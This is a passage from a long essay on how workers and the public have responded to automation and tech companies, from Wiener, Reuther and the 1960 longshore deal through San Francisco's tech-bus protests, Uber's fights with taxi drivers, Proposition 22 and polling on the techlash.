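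The last reply is that personal integrity requires the engineer not to take part in a wrong, whoever else might. On this view, her choice matters for more than its effects, so the argument holds even if the vendor replaces her within the hour. But her refusal would not help the agents. The argument also depends on the layoffs being wrong, as the complicity argument does.

Wiener did not think integrity was enough. If he merely stayed out, he wrote, the ideas would go to people "much less friendly to organized labor". The same concern can be a reason for an engineer to take a job. If her replacement would build software that handles whole calls, while she would push for a version that helps agents answer them, she may do more good by staying. This holds only if she has a real say in the design and uses it. Otherwise she is only making the replaceability argument, that someone else would do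 the work if she left.

### Union leaders and their members

Reuther did not try to keep automation out of the car plants. The fullest account from the shop floor is *Workers Battle Automation* (1960), a special issue of a workers' paper edited by Charles Denby, who had worked in the car industry since 1926. Denby writes that when Ford workers struck against automation in 1954, Reuther refused to support them and told them they "must not fight progress". John L. Lewis, the miners' leader, had also welcomed a new coal-cutting machine as progress. During the strike of 1949–50 he ordered miners back to work, but they stayed out until the owners met their demands on working conditions.

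Denby reports that one Chrysler department needed 950 men per shift for the 1955 model, 900 for 1956, 740 for 1957 and 450 for 1958. He says the 450 produced more than the 950 had. Those who stayed had to work faster. Before automation, they saw a time-study man, who timed each job with a stopwatch, about once a year. Afterwards they saw one forty times a day, and Denby caught some of the time-study men hiding the watch behind their backs.

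Denby was campaigning against automation and chose his witnesses to support that campaign. If car workers had blamed the designers of the machines, he would have had every reason to print it. He does criticise engineers, but for believing that automation means the end of heavy labour when workers see it as the end of the labourer. He directs most of his anger at the company, its foremen and time-study men, and the union leaders who sided with them. According to one account in the paper, the skilled men who looked after the machines had good jobs because nobody shouted at them and they "get paid for what they know".

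### The 1960 longshore agreement

West Coast dockworkers allowed employers to use labour-saving machines for a price, rather than owning the machines, as Wiener had suggested, or trying to suppress them. Their work rules had kept such equipment out and required employers to use more men than they wanted. According to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, union president Harry Bridges and his colleagues realised that they could not resist forever. The union had few allies in the labour movement and no help from the government, and its members wanted pensions and health benefits.

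Negotiations lasted from 1958 to October 1960, and members debated the terms in meetings along the coast. The agreement, quoted in Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*, let employers bring in any labour-saving equipment and be "relieved of the use of unnecessary men". In return, the existing workforce got guaranteed employment, higher wages and better benefits, according to Labor Arts, a labour history site. FoundSF estimates that shippers saved about $200 million under the contract, which ran until 1966.

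The 1960 deal was good for the men who signed it. Truck-sized containers later replaced most of the old hand loading and eliminated thousands of union jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Port Labor Deal Struck*. By the time of that article, the remaining longshoremen were among the best-paid manual workers in the country, earning between about $80,000 and more than $150,000 a year. The deal mostly hurt men who would have become longshoremen in later years and had no vote on it, like the would-be applicants in the call-centre example. Unions still bargain over port automation, and now over AI.

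### The Triple Revolution

In the early 1960s unemployment stayed above 5%, and the press wrote constantly about automation. On 22 March 1964 a group of writers, economists and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. Its signatories included the civil rights leader Bayard Rustin and the union leader Ralph Helstein, according to Dissent's *The Triple Revolution*. The memorandum described revolutions in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", but was mostly about cybernation, the combination of computers with self-regulating machines.

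The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) argued that machines could soon produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour. Most people could buy goods only because they had jobs, so as jobs disappeared, fewer people would be able to buy what the machines made. The committee said that creating jobs by stimulating demand was no longer a solution, and that the government should instead guarantee every family an adequate income as a right. It wanted more automation and rejected proposals to slow technology down.

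Output per hour of work had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, well above the historical average. About 30% of Black teenagers were unemployed. Only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962 had come from private industry without government help. The committee also thought the true number of unemployed people was at least 8 million, rather than the official 4 million, because many had given up looking for work.

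### The 1966 commission

Congress was also worried about automation, and in August 1964 it set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress to study it. The members included Reuther, the economist Robert Solow, and Thomas Watson Jr., the head of IBM. Watson dissociated himself from every recommendation that involved computers, because IBM sold them. In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission rejected the idea that the country was about to produce more than it could use. Output per hour had grown by 2% a year before 1945 and by 3.2% since 1947, which the commission considered a substantial increase but not a sharp break with the past.

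The commission argued that unemployment rises unless the economy grows as fast as output per hour and the labour force combined, less any fall in working hours. For the decade ahead it expected output per hour to rise by 2.8% a year and the labour force by 1.9%, at least for the first five years. Working hours had been falling by 0.3% to 0.4% a year. The economy therefore had to grow by more than 4% a year to keep unemployment where it was, and it had seldom grown faster than 3.5% for long.

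The commission explained the unemployment of the 1950s with the same arithmetic. The economy grew by only 2.4% a year from 1953 to 1960, and unemployment rose, which another 0.4 points of growth a year would have prevented. After 1960 growth averaged more than 4.5%, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965. The commission concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It blamed the high unemployment of the 1950s on "passive public policy", and so held the government responsible rather than employers or engineers.

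This was strong evidence against the Triple Revolution committee, which had said that stimulating demand would not work. It did work after the tax cuts of 1964. But the committee had also argued that military spending was propping up employment, and the commission expected the war in Vietnam to reduce unemployment further.

The two groups were closer on policy. The commission recommended an income floor for families, and public jobs for people who couldn't find other work. It also wanted a national computer system to match workers with vacancies, and help for families who had to move away from declining areas. Reuther and four other members supported the report but complained that it lacked a "tone of urgency". Two members from industry thought it gave technology too little credit.

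### How Wiener's forecast turned out

The national unemployment rate never came near what Wiener feared. He had written that the coming slump would make the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke", according to the online essay about him. In February 1966, within the ten to twenty years he had forecast, the rate was 3.8%, according to the blog Conversable Economist (2014). Even if the Triple Revolution committee was right that 8 million people wanted work, they made up roughly a tenth of the labour force, half the rate of 1938. His warning about a war did not come true either. The Korean War began the year after his letter, and unemployment was 2.9% in 1953, though Korea took far fewer workers than the world war he probably had in mind.

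*Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* argues that Wiener overlooked how economies adjust, using an example from the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Thirty workers make 10 hot dogs and 10 buns, with two workers needed for each hot dog and one for each bun. If a machine halves the labour needed for a hot dog, the same 30 workers can make 15 of each, and nobody need be out of work for long. The example assumes that people can afford to buy 15 hot dogs, which is the commission's point about demand, and that a hot-dog maker can easily become a baker.

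One reader of the essay objected that Wiener's forecast had not failed, because it concerned machines that could replace the ordinary human brain, and nobody had built one. This is a fair defence of his reasoning but not of his timing, since he gave Reuther a timeline of ten to twenty years.

Some trades and places did suffer a disaster. According to the commission, coal mining lost 46% of its jobs between 1947 and 1954. The number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. In early 1966, after two good years, factories still had 700,000 fewer production and maintenance jobs than at the end of the Korean War.

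The largest of these losses were on farms, where cotton pickers, combine harvesters and chemicals replaced workers. Wiener was worried about machines that replaced human judgment, and his computers had little to do with the farm losses. The factory losses are closer to his forecast. The essay about him quotes an estimate that the first wave of automation, from the 1960s, eliminated the jobs of more than a million factory workers, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union.

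The harm from losing a job depended on what other work was available nearby. The commission found the worst cases among people with specialised skills in isolated places, above all coal miners, and it called Appalachia "evidence of our failure to cope". Many Black farm workers moved to the cities to look for work, but arrived as factories there were cutting the semi-skilled jobs they could have done.

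## Ride-hailing, tech buses and protest in the cities, 2009–2020

In the 2010s, software engineers in San Francisco lived on the same streets as people who resented their industry, whereas car workers in the 1950s had seldom met the people who designed their machines. Protesters in San Francisco blamed tech workers mainly for rising rents and evictions. In the same years, taxi drivers in many countries were losing passengers to Uber, a San Francisco company founded in 2009, and they protested against the company and the officials who let it operate.

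### The bus blockades

Google, Apple and Facebook had their main offices well south of San Francisco, but many of their employees preferred to live in the city. The companies ran private coaches for them, which residents called "Google buses" regardless of which company ran them. The coaches carried 18,000 workers, according to *Hackers?* (2014), a radio essay by the linguist Geoff Nunberg on KVPR. They picked up passengers at public bus stops, where other vehicles needed a permit.

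On 9 December 2013 a group called Heart of the City surrounded a Google coach in the Mission District. According to one of its organisers, Leslie Dreyer, in *Google Bus Blockades for a Right to the City*, the protesters wore fluorescent vests, posed as officials of an invented city agency and issued a fine of about $1 billion. They calculated it by applying the $271 fine for using a bus stop without a permit to two years of private shuttle stops, which the city's transport agency estimated at about 7,100 each working day. The group wanted the industry to pay for affordable housing, public transport and help for tenants facing eviction.

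That morning Max Bell Alper, a union organiser posing as a Google employee, shouted at the protesters. A video of him spread widely, and KQED, a local public broadcaster, had to update its story when his identity emerged. Mayor Ed Lee told people to "stop blaming tech".

Protesters held three more rush-hour actions on 20 December, and someone smashed a window of a Google bus in Oakland. In West Oakland, protesters handed out a leaflet addressed to the passengers, which KQED (2013) printed in full. In it they wrote, "You, your employers, and the housing speculators are to blame", and added that the passengers were "not innocent victims" and should quit their jobs. Some passengers took the protests lightly. At a later blockade, which Rebecca Solnit described in the London Review of Books, a young Google employee danced with a protester's sign.

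The city legalised the stops in January 2014 and charged the companies $1 for each one. Opponents argued that the scheme needed an environmental review, partly because it would displace poorer residents, but they lost a vote of the city's Board of Supervisors in April. Dreyer nevertheless considers the blockades a success because journalists who came to cover the buses also interviewed people facing eviction. Some companies also donated more. Twitter, which had received a city tax break, promised to raise its donations from $75,000 in 2013 to $388,000 in 2014, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech industry in San Francisco addresses backlash* (2014).

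### The protest at Anthony Levandowski's house

On 21 January 2014, the day the city approved the shuttle scheme, a group called the Counterforce went to the Berkeley home of Anthony Levandowski, a Google engineer known for his work on the driverless car. The group said its members rang his doorbell at 7 a.m., held up a banner and blocked his driveway for 45 minutes. They then blocked a Google bus nearby until police moved them on.

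They also left leaflets around the neighbourhood. In the headline, which Mission Local (2014) reproduced, the group accused Levandowski of "building an unconscionable world of surveillance, control and automation" and added, "He is also your neighbor." They claimed that he was developing "war robots for the military" and, according to Mother Jones' *In the Bay Area, Anti-Google Protests Get Creepy* (2014), held him responsible for gentrification, destructive gold mining and Chinese sweatshops. Members had watched him leave the house carrying a baby and looking at a tablet, and they compared him to a robot. The Verge's *This anarchist collective is demanding $3 billion from Google* quotes their claim that people like him were "gentrifying neighborhoods, flooding the market with noxious commodities". They encouraged readers to block buses and to steal from the tech workers whose children they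 looked after.

Levandowski's connection to these harms varied widely. He had worked on Street View, Google's collection of street photographs, so he was closely connected to any harm it did to privacy. As a resident, he may have added slightly to demand for housing in Berkeley. His connection to gold mining was remote. In the passages that reporters quoted, the group never mentioned the drivers whom driverless cars might put out of work, although the economics blog Marginal Revolution's *One salvo in the fight against driverless cars* (2014) treated the protest as resistance to such cars. Crowds did attack driverless cars years later.

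Some local journalists doubted that much of a protest had taken place. 48 Hills' *City Beat* (2014) pointed out that the story rested on anonymous posts without pictures, that nobody had called the Berkeley police to the house, and that none of the groups behind the bus protests had taken part. But the leaflets were real, and other accounts put the number of protesters at about a dozen.

The Counterforce explained its choice of target in a statement quoted in Salon's *The tech protests get personal* (2014). Critics of the bus blockades had argued that individual Google employees were not to blame, but the group wrote that "All of Google's employees should be prevented from getting to work." This treats every employee as a full participant in whatever the company does, regardless of what each one knew or could have changed. Salon's columnist called the action "demonization" that would win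 sympathy for tech workers. The Berkeley economist Enrico Moretti told The Verge that singling out individuals was "ethically questionable" and unrepresentative of local opinion, though he thought it was working.

In April protesters visited two more Google employees at home. The Counterforce accused Kevin Rose, a partner at the company's investment arm, of raising rents by funding start-ups. "It's mostly landlords though, right?" he asked, and a protester replied, "No, it's people like you." A separate group, Eviction Free San Francisco, protested against Jack Halprin, a Google lawyer who was trying to evict seven tenants from a building he owned. Their complaint was about his conduct as a landlord, so it did not depend on his employer.

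### Did tech workers raise the rents?

Protesters argued that newcomers on high salaries outbid everyone else for a limited number of homes. San Francisco limited rent increases for existing tenants in older buildings, so landlords gained more by getting them out as market rents rose, which made evictions more likely. The Ellis Act, a state law, let landlords evict tenants who had done nothing wrong if the landlords were taking the building off the rental market, often to sell it.

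The timing supports this argument. Mother Jones reported that rents in many neighbourhoods had risen by around 40% since 2011, while the tech companies were hiring quickly. In December 2013, Elmer-DeWitt's *Bus stoppage* reported an average rent of $3,096 and evictions at a 12-year high.

For her master's thesis at Berkeley, the city planner Alexandra Goldman found that rents within walking distance of tech bus stops were rising up to 20% faster than rents further away, according to Gizmodo's *Yes, the Google Bus is affecting rental prices in San Francisco*. She suggested that people with a free ride to work can spend more on housing. She warned that her results did not prove that the stops caused the difference, and companies would naturally put stops where many employees already lived. Even if the stops raised rents nearby, they may have drawn tenants from other parts of the city and lowered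 rents there.

The Anti-Eviction Mapping Project counted evictions of tenants who were not at fault. Geography Realm's *Maps Show How Tech Bus Stops Are Affecting San Francisco Evictions* reports that these rose by 42% from 2011 to 2012 and by 57% the next year, and that 69% of them happened within four blocks of a known shuttle stop. The rise is large, but the 69% means little without knowing how much of the city's rented housing lay within four blocks of a stop. Much of it may have, since San Francisco is only about seven miles across and the shuttles used more than 200 stops.

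Others blamed the shortage of housing. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature, calculated in *California's High Housing Costs* (2015) that the number of homes in the San Francisco and San Jose areas had grown by 0.7% a year over two decades, compared with 1.4% in Seattle, which had a similar economy. At Seattle's rate, the two areas would have had about 15% more homes. The office attributed the slow building to opposition from residents, environmental rules, a lack of financial incentives for local governments to approve housing, and limited land.

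The two explanations are compatible. Building had been slow for decades, so the shortage does not explain why rents jumped after 2011. But the tech boom would have raised rents much less if developers had been able to build. The office estimated that a county that moved from the slowest fifth for building to the fastest fifth in the 2000s would have had rents about 10% lower in 2010. That is a meaningful difference, but much smaller than a 40% rise in asking rents. Moretti estimates that each new tech job creates five more outside the industry, which further increases demand for housing.

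The rent argument is weak when applied to an individual engineer, because if she moved out, her landlord would probably let the flat to another engineer. The companies had more influence. Dreyer complains that they persuaded Silicon Valley towns to approve huge campuses without planning homes for the staff, which pushed the demand for housing into San Francisco and Oakland.

### "Techie" and "tech bro"

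"Techie" used to be a mild word for somebody good with computers. But when the San Francisco Chronicle interviewed people working on laptops in coffee shops in late 2013, some found it insulting. They preferred "hackers", "makers" or "coders", and a venture fund partner compared "techie" to a racial slur, according to SFist (2013). Nunberg thought the word had gone from suggesting "a computer whiz with no social skills" to "one with no social conscience". He attributed the change partly to public remarks by people in the industry, such as the start-up chief executive who called people on the downtown streets "trash" and "degenerates". Newitz (2014), in *Why techies are the new yuppies*, argued that the word had come to mean the industry's rich business class, much as "yuppie" had in the 1980s.

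The word "tech bro" appeared in the early 2010s. Merriam-Webster defines it as a usually disapproving term for a man who works in technology, and one of the dictionary's earliest quotations, from December 2013, links tech bros to higher housing prices and inequality. Writers later applied the word to owners as well. The dictionary quotes a May 2026 New York Times column that uses it for Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Larry Ellison. Some men in the industry now cheerfully call themselves tech bros.

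Both insults were about wealth and manners, and people who used them seldom meant that the engineer had built something that took someone's job. The words also made it easy to blame a junior programmer for a billionaire's behaviour.

### How ride-hailing undercut taxis

Most large cities limit the number of taxis and set their fares. In return, licensed drivers usually have the sole right to pick up passengers who hail them in the street. Cars booked in advance face lighter rules, and before smartphones they were too slow to compete for most trips. Uber's app, launched in San Francisco in 2010, found the nearest car and sent it within minutes. A booked car was now almost as convenient as a hailed one, so the right to pick people up in the street lost much of its value.

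Uber began with professional limousine drivers. In 2012 its rivals Lyft and Sidecar let people give rides in their own cars, and Uber soon followed. Anyone with a suitable car could now compete with taxis without buying a licence, and no rule limited how many did. More drivers meant shorter waits, which attracted more passengers and, in turn, more drivers. California legalised the services in 2013.

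Ride-hailing drivers also went through cheaper background checks. The San Francisco Bay Guardian reported that the authorities in San Francisco checked taxi drivers' fingerprints against federal records going back 100 years, while private checks could go back only seven. An Uber driver who struck and killed a six-year-old girl on New Year's Eve 2013 had passed the company's check despite an arrest for reckless driving nine years earlier.

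Uber is a platform company, which connects buyers and sellers through software and treats the people who do the work as independent. Its drivers paid for their own cars and fuel, and the company did not owe them a minimum wage or sick pay. It also had investors willing to cover heavy losses, about $4.5 billion in 2017, so it could keep many fares below the taxi rate.

The software also made drivers more productive. The economists Judd Cramer and Alan Krueger found in *Disruptive Change in the Taxi Business* (2016) that the share of working time drivers spent with a passenger in the car was about 30% higher for UberX, the company's cheaper service, than for taxis. They credited better matching of drivers with riders, the larger number of cars and passengers, and taxi rules that often made cabs return empty from other towns.

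A taxi driver's pay falls faster than her fares. Suppose she rents a licensed cab for $100 a shift, spends $20 on fuel and carries 18 passengers who pay $15 each. She takes $270 and keeps $150. If a third of her passengers switch to an app, she takes $180 and keeps $60, which is 60% less. San Francisco taxis lost more than a third of their trips. The city's transport agency reported that the average taxi made 1,424 trips a month in March 2012 and 504 in July 2014.

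### London and Paris

On 11 June 2014 thousands of London's black cab drivers blocked the streets around Trafalgar Square in protest against Uber. The drivers spend three years or more memorising the city's streets for an exam called the Knowledge, and satellite navigation had made that skill much less valuable. Their legal complaint, however, was only about taximeters, which the law reserved for black cabs. They argued that a phone counted as a taximeter if it calculated a fare from time and distance, but the High Court rejected the argument in October 2015. The protest gave Uber publicity, and the company claimed that new sign-ups in London were 850% higher than a week earlier.

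The protests in Paris were more violent. Taxi drivers there often paid more than €200,000 for a licence, while Uber's UberPop service let people without a licence carry passengers in their own cars. On 25 June 2015 taxi drivers blocked the roads to the airports, burned tyres and attacked cars they suspected were being driven for Uber, some with passengers inside. The government ordered a ban on UberPop that day, and Uber suspended the service the following week. A Paris court later fined the company €800,000, half of it suspended, and also fined two of its managers.

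The taxi drivers wanted authorities to apply taxi licensing rules to Uber, so they took their complaint to governments and courts. They objected to the company's business model, and the engineers who wrote its software played almost no part in the dispute. When taxi drivers in Paris did attack individuals, their victims were mostly other drivers, much as some of the Swing rioters had attacked Irish labourers. In San Francisco, protesters objected to the tech workers themselves, who lived in the neighbourhood and earned more than their neighbours. Regulators could not stop these workers from renting flats, so the protesters went to their bus stops and homes.

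### New York's medallions

A yellow cab in New York needs a medallion, a metal plate fixed to the bonnet. The city has issued fewer than 14,000, and owners can sell them. Many immigrant drivers borrowed heavily to buy one, expecting to drive for years and then sell it to pay for their retirement. The price passed $1 million around 2014, but by 2018 some medallions were selling for less than $200,000.

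Drivers and officials mostly blamed Uber and Lyft for the fall in New York taxi medallion prices. Brian Rosenthal of the New York Times, in *"They Were Conned"* (2019), found that much of the price had been a bubble. Between 2002 and 2014, medallions rose from about $200,000 to more than $1 million while drivers' incomes barely changed. Lenders made loans that drivers could never repay out of fares, and the city promoted medallions as an investment while earning money from selling them. Ride-hailing reduced the income a medallion could bring in and helped burst the bubble. But even without Uber, a driver who bought at the top would have been in trouble once lenders stopped refinancing the loans.

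In 2015 New York Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting the growth of ride-hailing but dropped the idea after Uber campaigned against it, partly through its own app. In 2018 several professional drivers in financial trouble killed themselves. One of them, a black-car driver named Doug Schifter, had blamed de Blasio, the previous mayor and the state governor for letting too many cars onto the streets.

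On 8 August 2018 the New York city council voted to stop issuing new licences for hired vehicles for a year, except for wheelchair-accessible ones. New York was the first large American city to do this. By then the city had more than 100,000 hired vehicles, up from about 63,000 in 2015. The council also told the taxi regulator to set minimum pay for app drivers, which came to $17.22 an hour after expenses. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, whose members included competing yellow-cab and Uber drivers, had campaigned for both measures.

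### What happened to drivers' pay

In *Drivers of Disruption?* (2018), Thor Berger, Chinchih Chen and Carl Benedikt Frey compared drivers' pay and employment in American cities before and after Uber arrived with the trend in cities it had not yet reached. The hourly earnings of waged taxi drivers fell by about 10% relative to the other cities. The number of waged drivers did not fall, and the number of self-employed drivers rose by about 50%.

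Uber therefore seems to have cut incomes without displacing many jobs, at least at first. A driver on $13 an hour who works 2,000 hours a year would lose about $2,600 a year. The count of self-employed drivers includes people who drove for Uber, so its increase does not show that taxi drivers were doing well. The study ends in 2015, before ride-hailing reached its full size. Earnings data also exclude the fall in medallion values, which cost many owners far more than the loss of pay.

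Uber also hoped to do without drivers. In 2014 its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, said rides were expensive because the passenger was also paying for the driver, and that driverless cars would change this. Two years later Uber bought a self-driving truck company founded by Levandowski, who had left Google.

### Proposition 22

Uber's classification of its drivers as independent contractors became a political issue in California. In 2018 the state's Supreme Court adopted a strict test under which a worker counts as an employee unless, among other things, the work falls outside the company's usual business. The legislature wrote the test into Assembly Bill 5, which took effect in January 2020. That August a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to treat their drivers as employees, and both companies threatened to stop operating in the state.

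The companies had already paid to put their own law before the voters. Proposition 22 made app-based drivers independent contractors and gave them some benefits. It guaranteed them 120% of the local minimum wage, but only for the time between accepting a trip and completing it, and added 30 cents a mile for the car. Drivers who worked enough hours also received money towards health insurance. The legislature can amend the law only with a seven-eighths majority.

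The value of the guarantee depended on how long drivers waited between trips. At the 2021 minimum wage of $14 for large employers, it was $16.80 for each hour on a trip. A driver who spent 60% of her time on trips was guaranteed about $10 for each hour logged in, before the mileage payment. The mileage payment of 30 cents was about half of what the federal tax authority then allowed for running a car. *The Uber/Lyft Ballot Initiative Guarantees Only $5.64 an Hour* (2019), by Ken Jacobs and Michael Reich of Berkeley, subtracted unpaid waiting, car costs, and the taxes and benefits that an employer would have covered. The companies replied that most drivers earned well above the guarantee and wanted to choose their own hours.

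Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other delivery companies spent about $200 million on the campaign for the measure, roughly ten times what unions and other opponents spent. It was the most expensive ballot measure in California up to that point. Uber also used its app to urge passengers and drivers to support it. A few Uber employees publicly disagreed, including the software engineer Kurt Nelson, who published an essay explaining why he would vote against the measure.

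On 3 November 2020, about 59% of California voters approved Proposition 22. The result is poor evidence of what Californians thought of Uber, because many had heard mostly from one side, and a passenger who disliked the company could still vote to keep rides cheap. Unions and drivers challenged the law in court, and the state's Supreme Court upheld it in 2024.

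## How technology companies lost public trust, 2015–2021

Americans had been losing trust in technology companies for several years by the time Californians voted on Proposition 22 in November 2020. Oxford Dictionaries shortlisted "techlash" for its 2018 word of the year. San Francisco tenants complained about rent and New York taxi drivers about fares. Most people in the national polls had other complaints, and few ranked lost jobs high among them.

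### The high point

Edelman, a public relations firm that surveys trust in many countries every year, found that 78% of Americans trusted the technology sector in 2012, according to the Brookings commentary *Techlash continues to batter technology sector* (2021). In 2015, 71% of Americans told Pew that technology companies had a positive effect on the country, and 17% said the effect was negative.

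Gallup's August industry ratings go back to 2001 and list the computer and internet industries separately. The percentages below, from Gallup (2024), are the shares of people with a very or somewhat positive view of each industry.

| August | Computer industry | Internet industry |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 73% | 55% |
| 2015 | 69% | 60% |
| 2016 | 66% | 53% |
| 2017 | 75% | 59% |
| 2018 | 60% | 45% |
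| 2019 | 61% | 43% |
| 2020 | 56% | 49% |
| 2021 | 51% | 35% |
| 2022 | 50% | 36% |
| 2024 | 52% | 36% |

The computer industry's 75% rating in the summer of 2017 was a record, but so was the 49% average across all 25 sectors. Over the next year the average fell by six points, while the computer industry's rating fell by 15 and the internet industry's by 14, so perhaps eight or nine points of each industry's fall were specific to technology. Gallup's *U.S. Business Sector Average Rating Worst Since 2008* (2022) reports that these two industries had lost more since 2017 than any others, and that much of their decline came before the pandemic.

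### How far trust fell

By July 2019 only 50% of Americans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country, and 33% thought the effect was negative, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies' impact* (2019). Positive views had dropped by similar amounts in both parties.

Edelman found that trust in the technology industry in the United States fell to 57% in 2021. Across all the countries it surveyed, trust fell less, from 77% in 2012 to 68%. Technology was still the most trusted industry worldwide, though trust had declined in 14 of 22 markets over the previous year. The United States had the largest drop, and the drops in most other advanced democracies were nearly as large.

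Brookings' *How Americans' confidence in technology firms has dropped* reports that average confidence fell between 2018 and 2021 for every institution in the American Institutional Confidence Poll, from Congress to the banks, but fell furthest for Facebook, Amazon and Google. The poll's researchers interviewed 5,400 people in the summer of 2018 and 2,370 of them again in 2021, along with some new respondents. People scored their confidence in each institution from 1 to 4. The three companies' average scores fell by between 13% and 18%; a 15% fall would take a score of 3 down to 2.55.

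Amazon was the second most trusted institution in 2018 and Google the fourth, but by 2021 both were near the middle of the list. Facebook went from third-lowest to lowest of all the institutions in both surveys. Confidence fell in every age group, but fastest among the youngest fifth of the people interviewed twice.

The researchers had expected trust to rise, because they thought the scandals after the 2016 election had already lowered it by 2018 and because people depended on Amazon for goods and Google for information during the pandemic. Gallup's rating of the internet industry rose six points in 2020 but fell 14 the next year.

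### Elections, privacy and market power

The sharp fall in the industry's Gallup ratings between August 2017 and August 2018 coincided with several scandals. Investigators found that Russian operatives had used Facebook and Twitter to influence the 2016 election. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's campaign, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a quiz app, mostly without their knowledge. Gallup suggested at the time that the lower ratings might reflect bad publicity about privacy and the flow of news online.

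The scandals cannot explain all of the lost trust. The American Institutional Confidence Poll began a few months after the Cambridge Analytica story, so the losses it recorded were in addition to any damage the story had already done. Confidence in Amazon also fell a great deal, although the company had no part in the scandal.

The most detailed survey of people's complaints is *Techlash?*, for which Gallup questioned 1,628 adults in December 2019. The Knight Foundation, which funds journalism, paid for it as part of a programme on trust, media and democracy. Respondents said how much each of eight issues concerned them and whether the government should have a major role in dealing with it.

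| Issue | Very concerned | Want a major government role |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation on the internet | 74% | 48% |
| Privacy of personal data online | 68% | 70% |
| Hate speech and abuse online | 56% | 45% |
| Power of large news media companies | 56% | 39% |
| Foreign interference in US elections | 53% | 80% |
| Power of large technology companies | 50% | 47% |
| Political ads on the internet | 38% | 37% |
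| Workers losing jobs to technology and AI | 30% | 35% |

In the same survey, 77% said that companies such as Facebook, Google, Amazon and Apple had too much power. When those people chose their reasons from a list of six, almost nine in ten said the companies might misuse customers' data, and nearly as many objected to how much data they held. Fewer chose the usual concerns of competition law, with 59% saying the companies left people with less choice and the same share saying they made it harder for new firms to compete. Gallup (2019) noted that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission were already looking into the companies' conduct towards competitors.

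These answers show what worried people at the end of 2019, which may differ from what changed their minds after 2015. There is at least some evidence that concern about privacy grew. In 2018, 43% of Facebook users were very concerned that the company was invading their privacy, up from 30% in 2011.

### Two parties, two complaints

Republicans and Democrats were about equally worried about privacy and the power of technology companies, but they disagreed about what the companies were doing to politics. In the Knight survey, 80% of Democrats were very concerned about foreign interference in elections, compared with 23% of Republicans. The figures for hate speech were 76% and 38%.

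Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that internet companies created more problems than they solved, by 58% to 41%. About half of Republicans and 27% of Democrats had no trust at all in social media companies to decide what people could post. Nearly nine in ten Republicans and 73% of Democrats thought the companies applied their rules unevenly. Trump had repeatedly accused the companies of treating conservatives unfairly, and Pew found in 2018 that 72% of Americans thought social media sites probably censored political views that the companies disliked.

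Many Democrats wanted the companies to remove more posts, while many Republicans thought they already removed too many. A company that removed more to satisfy the first group would confirm the second group's suspicions. Democrats were also more likely to want the government to break up the largest companies, with six in ten in favor compared with 39% of Republicans.

By 2019, Democrats had become more critical of technology companies but still viewed them much more favorably than large corporations. In a Pew survey that year, 54% of Democrats said technology companies had a positive effect on the country, and 17% said the same of large corporations. Among Republicans, the figures were 44% for technology companies and 45% for large corporations.

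Opinion moved again after Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump's accounts in January 2021. Gallup asked about "technology companies, such as Amazon, Facebook and Google" in August 2019 and again in early 2021. Over that period, positive views fell from 46% to 34% and negative views rose from 33% to 45%. Republicans and independents changed their views the most, according to Sharyl Attkisson's *POLL* (2021), a journalist's summary of the results.

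Some of the Republican shift probably had nothing to do with the suspensions, or with technology at all. Gallup's *Image Ratings of Several U.S. Industries Tumble* (2021) gives the parties' ratings for August 2020 and August 2021, before and after Trump left office. Republicans' rating of the internet industry fell by 18 points and their rating of the computer industry by 16. But their average rating of all industries also fell by 16 points, as people tend to think worse of business when their party loses the White House. Democrats' rating of the internet industry fell by eight points, even though they rated industries overall slightly better than the year before. The smaller Democratic drop is therefore better evidence of a grievance against internet companies in particular.

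### Where lost jobs ranked

Losing jobs to technology ranked last among the eight concerns in the Knight survey by the share of people who were very concerned, and last among the areas where people wanted the government to have a major role. Views differed little by party, with between 28% and 31% of Democrats, Republicans and independents very concerned. Another 42% of Americans were somewhat concerned, so most people had at least some concern about it. Counting both answers, job loss ranks seventh, ahead of political advertising.

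The ranking partly reflects the date. In December 2019, American unemployment was about 3.5%, close to its lowest in fifty years, and ChatGPT would not be released for another three years. The ranking also reflects the interests of the people who wrote the questions. Knight Foundation/Gallup's *Key Trends on Media, Tech and Local News* (2020), a later questionnaire in the series, has 45 questions and a long section on misinformation, but mentions lost jobs only as one item in each of two lists. Jobs were not among the six reasons respondents could choose for thinking that technology companies had too much power.

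Even so, everyone in the 2019 survey was asked about lost jobs, and 70% did not say they were very concerned. The question also did not mention technology companies, so someone worried about a robot in a car plant would have given the same answer as someone worried about Amazon.

Work became part of the techlash through platform companies such as Uber. Brookings' 2021 commentary lists limits on the gig economy among the local restrictions on technology, and reports that local officials objected to companies classing workers as independent contractors. Like the taxi drivers' protests, this dispute was more about pay and legal status than about machines replacing people.

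These polls did not cover engineers either, though employees at Google and elsewhere were publicly protesting against some of their employers' projects. Some did cover chief executives. In a SurveyMonkey poll for *Fortune*, 69% of Americans had a favourable view of Tim Cook of Apple and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and 63% had a favourable view of Jeff Bezos of Amazon. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had a much lower rating.

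### Why computers stayed popular

Gallup's 59% rating for the computer industry in 2025 was 35 points higher than its figure for confidence in large technology companies. An August 2019 poll helps to explain the gap because it asked about industries and named companies using the same answer scale (Gallup, 2019). The computer industry got 61%, the internet industry 43%, and "technology companies, such as Amazon, Facebook and Google" 46%. The 15-point gap between computers and the named companies must therefore come from what people were thinking about. The companies' rating was close to the internet industry's, which suggests that people associated them with search, shopping and social media more than with machines.

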